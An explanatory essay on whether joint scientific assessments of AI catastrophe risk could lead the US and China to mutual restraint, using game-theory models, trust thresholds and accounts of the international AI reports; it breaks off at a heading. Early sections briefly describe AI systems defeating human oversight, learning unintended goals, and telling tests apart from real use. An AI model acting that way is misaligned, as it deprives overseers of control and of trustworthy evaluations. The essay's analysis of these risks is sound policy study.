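# Can Shared Scientific Assessments Bring Rival States to Common Beliefs About AI Catastrophe Risk?

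## What are shared scientific assessments, and why would rivals' beliefs about AI risk matter?

In a shared scientific assessment, experts from several states review the evidence on a risk and report jointly to their governments. Long-running assessments cover climate change, biodiversity and radiation. Since 2023, governments have also sponsored them for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in the United States and China are competing to build AI systems that could replace people in most mental work, and some researchers think this race could end in disaster for both countries. If both governments came to believe that, each might prefer to slow down, provided the other did too. Supporters of shared assessments hope they can help bring both governments to that belief.

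The word "assessment" has a fairly settled meaning in environmental policy. Mitchell and others defined it in 2006 as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge for use in decisions, and a Group of Experts adopted their definition in *Assessments Can Inform Decision Making*. "Formal" means an outsider can tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. "Selected" means the work has a defined scope. An open letter doesn't meet this definition. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, but its purpose was to demand a pause, not to review the evidence.

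Three kinds of assessment matter for AI. Standing international reports, such as the *International AI Safety Report* and those of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, periodically update governments on research findings. Dialogues between scientists of rival states, often called Track II because the participants do not speak for their governments, tend to end in a joint statement. Panels modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) let governments help decide the wording. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how delegates from 195 states approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line.

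### A risk without past cases

Catastrophe risk here means the chance that racing to advanced AI ends in civilisation-scale harm to all sides. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, includes new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers among the routes to such harm. But the argument about restraint centres on loss of control over AI.

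The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It gives three conditions for this: the systems must be capable enough to defeat human oversight, they must tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them where they can do damage, for instance with access to power grids or cloud computing. The harmful tendency can arise without malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal the researchers never intended, and nothing in training had exposed the difference.

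Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases, because there are none. Estimates rest on forecasts of how capable future systems will be, how they will behave and where people will use them, and experts disagree about all of these. Some consider human extinction plausible; others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would detect the danger in time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of the probability of extinction are around 5%. It also cites survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more.

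The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting theirs before December 2025. By then, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of task they could manage had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and if that trend continued, it would more than triple in the year after the cut-off. The report's judgement that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control therefore applies to the systems of 2025. Testing has also become harder, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which they may adopt measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

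### Two games that differ in one respect

A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why belief in the risk could matter. Suppose each of two states can either race, which means developing AI as fast as possible, or restrain itself, which means slowing down for safety. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for one state, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The rival's ranking is the same with the roles swapped.

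| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 | 1 |
| It races, the rival restrains | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| It restrains, the rival races | 4 | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, a state that races gets its first choice instead of its second, and if the rival races, it gets its third instead of its fourth. Both states therefore race and get their third choice, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. Trust does not help, since a state certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

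The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma, swaps the top two ranks and leaves the rest unchanged. The best reply to restraint is now restraint, while the best reply to racing is still racing, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) compared the two rankings in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a classic article on arms and mistrust. He also showed that real planners think this way, quoting a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the Persian–Afghan border, before Russia did. The memorandum considered the cases in which Britain built, Russia built or both built, but omitted the case in which neither did.

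A belief that racing endangers the racer could swap the top two ranks for AI, since a state that gets there first and then loses control of the system has not won anything. Abraham and colleagues weigh the expected gain from being first against the shared cost of a dangerous system. Their model is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain is larger, but when the cost is larger, mutual caution becomes a stable outcome alongside mutual racing. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, finds the same pattern with a different model, in which the believed probability of disaster determines which game the states are playing.

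Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumption used to justify a race to superintelligence also makes the race look suicidal. Advocates of a race assume that the first superintelligent system would overwhelm every other military. But a system that powerful could also overwhelm its owner if the owner lost control of it.

Others still hold that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues this on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while AI that escapes human intentions is a future one. In its formal model, a state's security depends only on its capability relative to its rival's, so a pause always hurts a state whose rival keeps going. The conclusion follows from this assumption, but the states' payoffs leave out catastrophe, so no new evidence about catastrophe could change their choices. The model may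 still describe some governments well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify the same ranking of outcomes as central to the pro-racing position and dispute it, arguing that racing is not in a state's own interest once its risks are counted.

### From expert agreement to restraint

If beliefs can change the game, a joint assessment might change the beliefs. The argument has five steps:

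1. Experts from both sides agree that the risk is high.
2. Each government raises its own estimate of the risk.
3. Each government learns that the other has done so.
4. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game.
5. Both states restrain themselves.

Abraham and colleagues set out nearly the whole sequence. They expect incentives to favour acceleration until there are ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. They also point out that if both governments came to share the view that the benefits of being first outweigh the dangers, they would be locked in the prisoner's dilemma, which supporters of assessments tend to overlook. Whether agreement favours restraint therefore depends on what the experts agree about.

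The argument depends most on agreement about extreme risks, but these are the area in which AI experts disagree most, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal for IPCC-style consensus-building at a leading AI conference. Careful wording can hide this disagreement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint text by researchers from many countries, states that racing "may be" against everyone's interests "if it involves cutting corners on risk management". A government could accept that statement and keep racing on the grounds that its own laboratories cut no corners.

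Even if the experts agree on something stronger, governments may not act. According to the US National Academies, for an assessment to settle a deadlocked policy debate, the science must support a clear answer and some policy-making body must have the issue on its agenda. The science on loss of control may not meet the first condition. Governments can also interpret the same information differently, or suspect that those who supply it stand to gain from being believed.

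Bringing officials into the drafting might win their confidence, but it could also expose the assessment to political pressure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants noted that the IPCC's consensus procedure had left it open to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. A similar body for AI would face that pressure from both states and the companies whose products it assessed. Pouget and colleagues see the same tension and expect AI to be a harder case than climate, because its effects are harder to measure, companies hold much of the data, and the subject is more closely tied to geopolitical rivalry.

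The third step requires the two governments' concern to be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is worried, knows that the other knows this, and so on. A published report gives both sides the same text, but each can see only that the other has received it, not whether the other believes it. According to Jervis, a hunter who wants the stag might still leave his post because another hunter may not understand the situation, may lack the self-control to let a rabbit pass, or may himself doubt a third hunter. Voicing such doubts gives everyone who hears them a new reason to defect.

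Even beliefs that both sides share openly may be too weak to change their incentives. A government can raise its estimate of catastrophe and still think the prize is worth the gamble. Or only one side may change course. In one scenario that Roussel and colleagues model, the leading state fears catastrophe and pauses, while the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and races. Whether both states hold back depends partly on how large they think the risk is relative to the prize.

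The last step can fail even when all the others are in place, because mutual racing remains stable in an assurance game. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, an American government puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligent system at 10%. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers those outcomes equally bad, so it builds. This government believes in the danger but races because it distrusts its rival. If it put the chance of China building one below 10%, it would hold back, even if its view of the technology stayed the same.

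An assessment of the technology does little to change that second number. Inspections might, but Katzke and Futerman note the standard problem that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. They are fairly optimistic that states could verify restraint on superintelligence without revealing much. Pouget and colleagues claim only that shared scientific understanding has been a precondition for progress on problems such as climate change, and they grant that it does not guarantee cooperation.

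### What it means for a state to believe something

All of this assumes that the United States and China each act as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues state the assumption openly. In their model, countries choose a strategy and companies carry it out. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption and list it as a limitation. They write that many actors within each nation play "nested games" of their own. An American administration facing an election every four years may make choices that make little sense for the country in the long run.

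Groups within a state can disagree about how dangerous AI is, or about how much the danger matters compared with their other aims. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on simulated AI races in which the government tended to focus on competition with China and the laboratories on rapid development. Armed forces and their suppliers may have reasons to want new weapons whatever the risk, and Jervis observed that such pressures make cooperation especially hard. He added that people who agree about the facts can still disagree about how much they would give up for a little more security.

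Scientists are another group, with views distinct from their government's. American researchers helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, but the published list of states that nominated members to its advisory panel includes China and not the United States.

The most workable definition is that a state believes the risk is high when the officials who can speed up or slow down development act on that estimate in budgets, rules and demands on companies. Speeches and expert reports are weaker evidence of such a belief than a decision that requires giving something up. The belief can also lapse because, as Jervis wrote of states content with the existing order, leaders cannot bind their successors, and minds change.

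A government's conduct is also an imperfect guide to its beliefs. A government will race whether it fears catastrophe but distrusts its rival or thinks the danger is imaginary. The rival sees the same behavior in both cases and has to guess which belief is behind it.

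## What must two states believe for mutual restraint to be stable?

Mutual restraint is stable when neither state would gain by starting to race while the other holds back. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. Whether restraint is stable depends on how likely each state thinks a catastrophe is and how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. The second estimate depends on what the state thinks its rival believes. An example with illustrative numbers shows how strong these beliefs have to be.

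### How much danger makes restraint worthwhile

Two states, A and B, each choose between racing and restraint. If only one races, it wins and gets 1, while the other gets 0. If both race, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. If both hold back, each gets 0.6. Any race, whether by one state or both, ends in catastrophe with probability p, in which case both states get −5 instead.

A lone racer wins with probability 1 − p and suffers the catastrophe with probability p, so its expected payoff is (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p. The same reasoning gives the other payoffs.

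| Outcome for the state | Payoff | p = 3% | p = 8% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| It races, the rival restrains | 1 − 6p | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Both race | 0.5 − 5.5p | 0.34 | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.60 |
| It restrains, the rival races | −5p | −0.15 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

Restraint is a state's best response to a rival's restraint only if 0.6 is at least 1 − 6p, which means p must be at least 6.7%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below that threshold and an assurance game when p is above it.

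If its rival races, a state does better by racing too. Its payoff is 0.5 − 5.5p if it races and −5p if it holds back, and the difference, 0.5(1 − p), is positive unless catastrophe is certain. The rival's racing exposes both states to catastrophe anyway, so a state that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning and is no safer.

Suppose A puts the risk at 10% and B puts it at 3%. B expects 0.82 from racing against a restrained rival, so it races whatever A does. A would have preferred mutual restraint, but if it knows B's estimate, it expects B to race, and its best reply is to race too. If new evidence moves B's estimate to 8%, B's payoff from racing against a restrained rival falls to 0.52, less than the 0.60 it gets from mutual restraint. The game then becomes an assurance game for both states. They don't need to agree on a number, as long as both estimates are above the threshold.

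The threshold depends on more than science. If a government counts catastrophe as −50 instead of −5, its threshold falls from 6.7% to 0.8%. If it expects only 0.5 from mutual restraint, its threshold rises to 8.3%. An expert panel can estimate p, but each government decides for itself how bad a catastrophe would be and how much it wants to win. Two governments could therefore accept the same estimate of p, yet that estimate could be above one's threshold and below the other's.

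The example also assumes that a state which cheats on a restrained rival is certain to win the race, barring catastrophe. Suppose instead that the rival would notice in time to respond, so that the cheater wins only three times in four. The threshold then drops to 2.6%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building safeguards for international agreements into AI chips, makes this the centre of its argument. It assumes a risk of catastrophe of at least 10% and a value of victory no more than 1.5 times that of the cooperative outcome. A state would then need odds of about three to one on winning before defection looked rational. (The figure follows if defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, since 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 is almost exactly 1.)

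The value of 1.5 is a judgement about what states want. The paper estimates that the prize would be worth 2 to 10 times the cooperative outcome if governments valued territory and resources in strict proportion to their size. If they cared mostly about keeping what they have, it would be close to 1. With a prize of 2 and a 10% risk, a state would need only a 56% chance of winning to prefer defection. Stability under "reasonable" parameters therefore depends a good deal on whether one thinks governments are expansionist. The paper leaves out cases where both sides think the risk is low, on the grounds that states would then have little interest in an agreement.

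### How much trust restraint requires

Crossing the threshold makes restraint possible, but a state that holds back still loses badly if its rival races. Suppose it believes that the rival will hold back with probability q. If the rival does hold back, restraint beats racing by 0.6 − (1 − 6p), or 6p − 0.4. If the rival races, restraint loses to racing by 0.5(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good overall when

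q(6p − 0.4) ≥ (1 − q) × 0.5(1 − p).

Solving for q gives the required trust, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which a state does at least as well by restraining itself:

required trust = 0.5(1 − p) / [0.5(1 − p) + 6p − 0.4].

| Believed risk of catastrophe | Required trust |
|---|---|
| 6.7% | 100% |
| 7% | 96% |
| 8% | 85% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 15% | 46% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 20% |

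Agreement that the risk is just above the threshold achieves little, because strategic rivals would still need a lot of confidence in each other. If experts persuaded both governments that the risk was 7%, mutual restraint would become possible in theory, but each government would have to be 96% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. Raising both estimates from 8% to 20% helps far more, because it cuts the required confidence from 85% to 33%. On these numbers, the more both governments fear the technology, the less they need to trust each other.

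The state that is less worried about catastrophe needs more reassurance. If A puts the risk at 10% and B puts it at 8%, A must be 69% confident that B will hold back, and B must be 85% confident that A will. If B's experience of A makes it only 75% confident, B races. If A knows this, it races too, even though 75% confidence in B would have been enough for A. An assessment that raised A's risk estimate further would not help much, because B is the state that lacks the confidence to hold back.

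The political scientist Andrew Kydd analyses this kind of game in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, which Roussel and colleagues cite for their own trust game. He defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In the example, a rival would rather return cooperation if it puts the risk above 6.7%. But it may still race if it doubts that the other side will cooperate. Required trust concerns what the rival will do, so a state has to judge whether the rival trusts it as well as what the rival prefers.

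*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar dependence on trust in a more elaborate model. Two firms advance a technology whose development could destroy them both, and each can stop for good at any time. Each suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops, whatever the danger. When this suspicion is strong, both race forever in every equilibrium and disaster is certain. At intermediate levels of trust, sensible firms stop at once in one equilibrium and no firm ever stops in another. When trust is high, the chance that two sensible firms race forever is small but not necessarily zero.

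In this model, stopping can require surprisingly little trust. For one set of parameters in the paper, the intermediate zone starts when a firm thinks its rival has about a 9% chance of being sensible, and the high-trust zone starts at about 17%. Disaster is so likely in that illustration, and a safe stop so valuable, that even a small chance of the rival stopping too justifies stopping. In the worked example, the required trust falls to 9% only when the believed risk reaches about 50%.

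The model also complicates the usual case for monitoring. If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because the rival will find out and follow. But it also becomes more attractive to keep racing until there is proof that the rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can therefore destroy an arrangement in which both firms stop together. Monitoring has to become much faster still before it can make stopping first worthwhile for one of them.

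### Why private persuasion can fail

Suppose scientists brief the two governments separately and in secret, and both briefings succeed. A now puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and B puts it at 8%. But each still thinks the other is sceptical and expects it to race. Both therefore race, although each now prefers mutual restraint and would hold back if it trusted the other to do so.

Telling A about B's change of mind may not be enough for mutual restraint. Suppose A learns that B's risk estimate has reached 8%, but B still thinks there is a 25% chance that A is unconvinced. B can then be at most 75% confident that A will hold back. It needs to be 85% confident to hold back itself, so it races. If A knows of this doubt, A races too.

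Restraint can also fail when B knows for certain that A is convinced, if A doesn't know that B knows. A sees a 40% chance that B still doubts that A is convinced and will race because of it. A's confidence that B will hold back is therefore at most 60%, below the 69% it requires, so A races even though both governments believe in the danger and each knows that the other does.

Common knowledge of the danger would end the chain, but Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a few rounds of confirmation can be useless. Two players would gain from a bold joint action in one situation and lose from it in another, and only one player learns which situation they are in. In the favourable situation, her computer sends a message to the other player's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and the exchange continues until a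 message is lost. Each message has a small probability of being lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and chooses whether to take the action.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through a version with two players named Lizzi and Joanna, in which the unfavourable situation has a probability of 51%. The argument proceeds by steps:

1. If the situation is unfavourable, Lizzi's computer sends nothing and she plays safe.
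2. If Joanna receives nothing, either the situation is unfavourable or Lizzi's message got lost. The first explanation is far more likely, so Joanna plays safe.
3. If Lizzi's computer sent one message and received no reply, either the message or the reply got lost. The message is slightly more likely, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. Joanna has therefore probably received nothing and will play safe, so Lizzi does too.
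4. The same reasoning applies to two messages, to three, and to any number after that.

The players never act boldly, even after a thousand confirmations, but this conclusion depends on the payoffs. At the third step, Lizzi has just under a 50% chance of finding a willing partner, and she plays safe because the bold action needs better odds than that. In the worked example, rounds of private confirmation would fail in the same way for states that are only moderately afraid, because the required trust is above 50% for any believed risk below 13.8%. At a believed risk of 20%, the required trust is 33%, so a chance of just under 50% would be enough and the chain of reasoning would stop at the third step.

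The proof also requires the players to be commonly certain of each other's rationality, and relaxing that assumption can restore coordination. Officials do not usually reason through a thousand levels of belief, but the short chains above, with one or two doubts, are realistic and are enough to prevent restraint.

### What a public report adds

The way the players communicate matters as much as the number of confirmations. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* changes Rubinstein's set-up by adding a mediator, who tells both players about the situation in the same way instead of telling one and leaving that player to inform the other. A player who receives the message can then infer that her partner probably received it too. This makes the bold action possible without full common knowledge, as long as messages fail rarely enough. How rarely depends on the payoffs.

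A joint assessment resembles this mediator. Suppose that when the danger is real, a report has some chance of convincing each government, independently of the other. If a convinced government needs to be 85% sure that the other will hold back, it will hold back too as long as the report has at least an 85% chance of convincing the other government and convinced governments hold back. At a believed risk of 20%, a 33% chance would be enough. A report that raises risk estimates a lot can therefore work with a lower chance of convincing each government than one that raises them slightly.

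In the example, 85% has to be the probability that a government believes the report. A government could receive the report and not believe it, because it might suspect the sponsors of trying to slow its AI development.

Publicity seems to change how people behave. In an experiment described in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, participants chose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a larger profit, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. Some pairs heard the payoffs over a loudspeaker, some heard them from a messenger who informed both partners, and some learned them separately. More participants tried to work together after the loudspeaker announcement. People apparently treat a public announcement as reason enough to act, without calculating endless layers of belief. These participants had little at stake compared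 with a government deciding whether to give up a military advantage, so the finding is better evidence about how publicity works than about how much it would affect rival states.

The political economist Chwe (1998), in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials*, uses the same idea to explain everyday practices. Mass ceremonies help to constitute power, and inward-facing circles help a group to coordinate. When people want a product partly because others will have it, its advertisers choose popular, expensive television shows, where viewers learn both about the product and that millions of others have just heard about it. Chwe argues that publicity matters as well as content. By that standard, launching an assessment jointly, with each delegation watching the other receive it, would show each government that the other has it, which posting the same text to both would not.

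*Faulty Communication*, a later study of Rubinstein's game, finds that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. The result also holds under more realistic assumptions about when messages arrive, and may hold when players choose whether to communicate. A state contains many players. If its military planners neither attend nor hear about a scientists' meeting, the rival must still guess what those planners believe, and their beliefs matter for restraint.

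Publicity can also spread a mistake. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study people who want their actions to suit the facts and to match what others do. Because a public signal helps these people predict each other's behaviour as well as learn about the world, they give it more weight than its accuracy alone justifies. If they have no useful information of their own, better public information always makes them better off. If they have independent sources, it can leave them better or worse off, because everyone may follow the public signal into the same error.

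Governments have independent sources, including intelligence agencies and access to their own laboratories. Suppose the true risk is 10%, each government's private evidence points to about that figure, and a cautious joint report says 5%. If both governments adopt the report's number, each will put the risk below the 6.7% threshold and expect the other to do the same. The report would have created common knowledge of a reason to race. How often that would happen depends on how accurate the assessment is compared with what governments already know.

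### Where trust decides the outcome

The worked example assumes that one state's restraint does not reduce the danger if the other races. Roussel and colleagues relax this assumption in a model of superintelligence. In their model, a state that pauses still moves toward superintelligence, but more slowly. If it wins, there is no danger, whereas a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. Since the paused state may still win, its pause lowers the overall danger somewhat even if the other races.

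The model has five main quantities. The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything. The safety level, s, is the chance that a winning racer avoids catastrophe, and technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable state wins. The model's key variable is the cost of catastrophe, measured in units of the value of a safe win.

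Take two equal rivals with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1. The paper's formulas divide the possible costs into three ranges:

- Below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do what the other does, so trust decides the outcome.
- Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

The last range has no counterpart in the worked example. At these settings, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18% of the time, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. But pausing cuts the state's own chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18%, so it is worthwhile only if the loss from catastrophe is nearly nine times the value of the prize. The worked example uses a loss of 5, which is in the middle range.

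These boundaries depend heavily on the assumptions. Doubling σ to 0.2 makes a racer's extra speed less decisive, and the range in which trust matters shifts down to about 0.8 to 2.2. At a cost of 5, both states would then pause even without trust. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7, with σ back at 0.1, gives a range of about 0.8 to 5.9. So beliefs about what winning would bring, and whether speed would secure it, can matter as much as beliefs about the danger.

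A moderate lead can also reduce the need for trust. If one state is far enough ahead to win 73% of contests in which both make the same choice, the range in which trust decides the outcome shrinks to between about 2.8 and 4.3. Both states race below that range. Above it, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard pauses too because it doesn't have to fear that the leader will race.

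Roussel and colleagues give both states the same cost of catastrophe and leave differing beliefs about it to later work. This gap matters because assessments are meant to change such beliefs. The formulas can easily be extended to cover differing beliefs, since each state's thresholds depend only on its own payoffs. Suppose that one of two equal rivals puts the cost at 1 and the other at 5. The first races whatever the second does, and the second races too because it can't justify pausing alone. If the second put the cost at 10, it would pause by itself and the first would race ahead. Raising alarm in only one state can therefore fail to produce mutual restraint, even if that state becomes worried enough to pause.

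### Danger, speed and hidden progress

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models rivals who can watch and respond to each other, a possibility that a single choice between racing and restraint leaves out. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady rate below their top speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all their profits. "Pacing" means keeping capability in step with safety. Although the model is about firms, Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

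The outcome depends on the average hazard, weighted by what a race would be worth. When this average is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, firms can sustain pacing but not unrestrained racing. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, and both firms may prefer pacing even though neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

The lower cutoff is the rate at which each firm's profit grows when both advance together. The upper cutoff is the faster rate at which a firm's profit grows when it advances while its rival stands still. Both rates, which are compared with the hazard, count only the extra speed of a race over safe progress. In one of the paper's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival never slows, gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. It would get 0.3448 by racing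 immediately, which is only about 1.5% more but enough to make it race.

Faster safety research, greater patience and a higher hazard all favour pacing. If safety advances quickly, a firm can advance quickly too without taking any risk, so it gains less by racing, even though safer technology might seem to make racing more attractive.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. The paper adds a fixed delay between a firm's internal progress and its deployment of the technology, when its rival can see it. During the delay, a firm can break the arrangement and build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. When the hazard is high, pacing survives any delay, and when it is low, no amount of transparency can sustain pacing. Racing remains an equilibrium in all three cases, however short the delay.

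The tolerable delay depends heavily on the size of the hazard. With the example's profit parameters and a hazard that stays constant once capability outruns safety, the maximum delay under the paper's formula is about 0.09 time units at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. A 50% higher hazard therefore lets firms tolerate roughly seven times as much secrecy. A convincing assessment could make imperfect monitoring good enough if it moved beliefs well past the lower cutoff.

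However, both firms in the model know the true hazard, and each knows that the other knows it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume the agreement that an assessment would have to create. Their results show what such agreement could support, but not whether two governments with different evidence would reach it.

### The objection that shared danger cancels out

A more radical objection is that belief in catastrophe won't restrain a race at all once it has begun. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states deciding whether to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy takes most or all of the prize if the system is safe, but both states suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore the same for the state that deploys first and the state that follows.

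Tan finds the prize at which states rush to be first by setting the two payoffs equal. The loss from catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels, so this prize depends on the cost of deployment, the chance that the system is safe and the share left for the loser, but not on how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose deployment costs 1, the system is safe with probability 90%, and the winner takes the whole prize. States will rush to deploy once the prize is worth 1.1. If ruin means a loss of 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth at least 12.2. Tan calls the range between those figures the "suicide region", where each state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. Worse catastrophes widen the region because they raise the upper figure but not the lower one.

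This result also holds in the worked example. If B is certain to race, A's payoff includes −5p whether or not A races. That term cancels when A compares its options, leaving an advantage of 0.5(1 − p) for racing, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect A's choice.

When B restrains, by contrast, A's racing is the only source of danger. A gets −5p by racing and avoids it by restraining, so the risk term does not cancel when A compares the two choices. A state that is unsure what its rival will do has to weigh both cases, which is why the trust it needs in order to restrain falls as the risk rises. Tan's result holds at zero trust and weakens as trust grows. He makes a similar distinction, noting that Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, whereas he takes the opponent's acceleration as given.

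The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the race has already gone too far for either state to expect restraint. If it has, an assessment of the danger alone won't help, and the states need evidence about each other's conduct. Tan allows that reliable verification could provide that evidence. A state that knows its rival can't deploy for a long time can again weigh the prize against the danger, and may decide to wait. He also warns of a "breakout" problem near the end of a race, when a lagging state that sees its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Sharing the prize would reduce that temptation, and if the winner and loser split it equally, neither would gain by going first.

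The cancellation also fails when a state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. The state then sees following as more dangerous than leading, so the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more eagerly it races to keep the technology away from a less careful developer. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". By the same formula, if a state believes its rival is the safer developer, expecting a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to hold back.

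The effect of an assessment depends on whether it raises A's estimate of the risk for both states or only for B. Suppose A initially puts the risk at 8% whoever wins the race, so its required trust is 85%. If A raises its estimate to 15% for a win by B but keeps 8% for its own, its required trust rises to 89%. If A instead becomes convinced that the risk is 15% whoever wins, its required trust falls to 46%.

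## What do the international AI reports tell governments about catastrophe?

The worked example assumed each government already had an estimate of the risk. To form one, governments can draw on two international assessments, the *International AI Safety Report* and the publications of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both warn about loss of control, but neither estimates how likely it is.

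### Who writes them

World leaders commissioned the Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, as an evidence base for decisions about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Two shorter updates appeared in between: *First key update* (2025), which the Australian Government republished, on 15 October 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) in November. The report's chair and lead writers explained why they added the updates in an opinion piece, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

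Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report. He is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the most prominent scientists to warn of catastrophic risks from AI. More than 30 people write the report, and over 100 experts contribute. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member. Australia, for example, nominated a research director at its national science agency. The nominees review a draft, but they may give "technical feedback only", and the writers decide what to do with it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), on the chair's website, describes the expert writers as having full discretion over the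 content.

Governments therefore can't soften passages they dislike, but they also haven't agreed to any of the text. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and the United States declined to back the 2026 edition. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but none of the leading Chinese developers.

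The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal basis. The General Assembly established it through resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 and later appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Two are from the United States and two from China, although the US government voted against the appointments. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. According to the web page for the *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will be ready in time for the second such meeting, in New York in May 2027.

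Here, too, the experts control the text. The UN neither reviews nor approves the findings, and governments do not go through them line by line as they do with climate summaries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator for a bloc of developing countries, says that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but governments need assessments that take account of political realities. Both AI bodies lean towards scientific freedom, though the UN panel has somewhat more political standing because governments chose its members.

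### What the Safety Report tells governments about extreme risks

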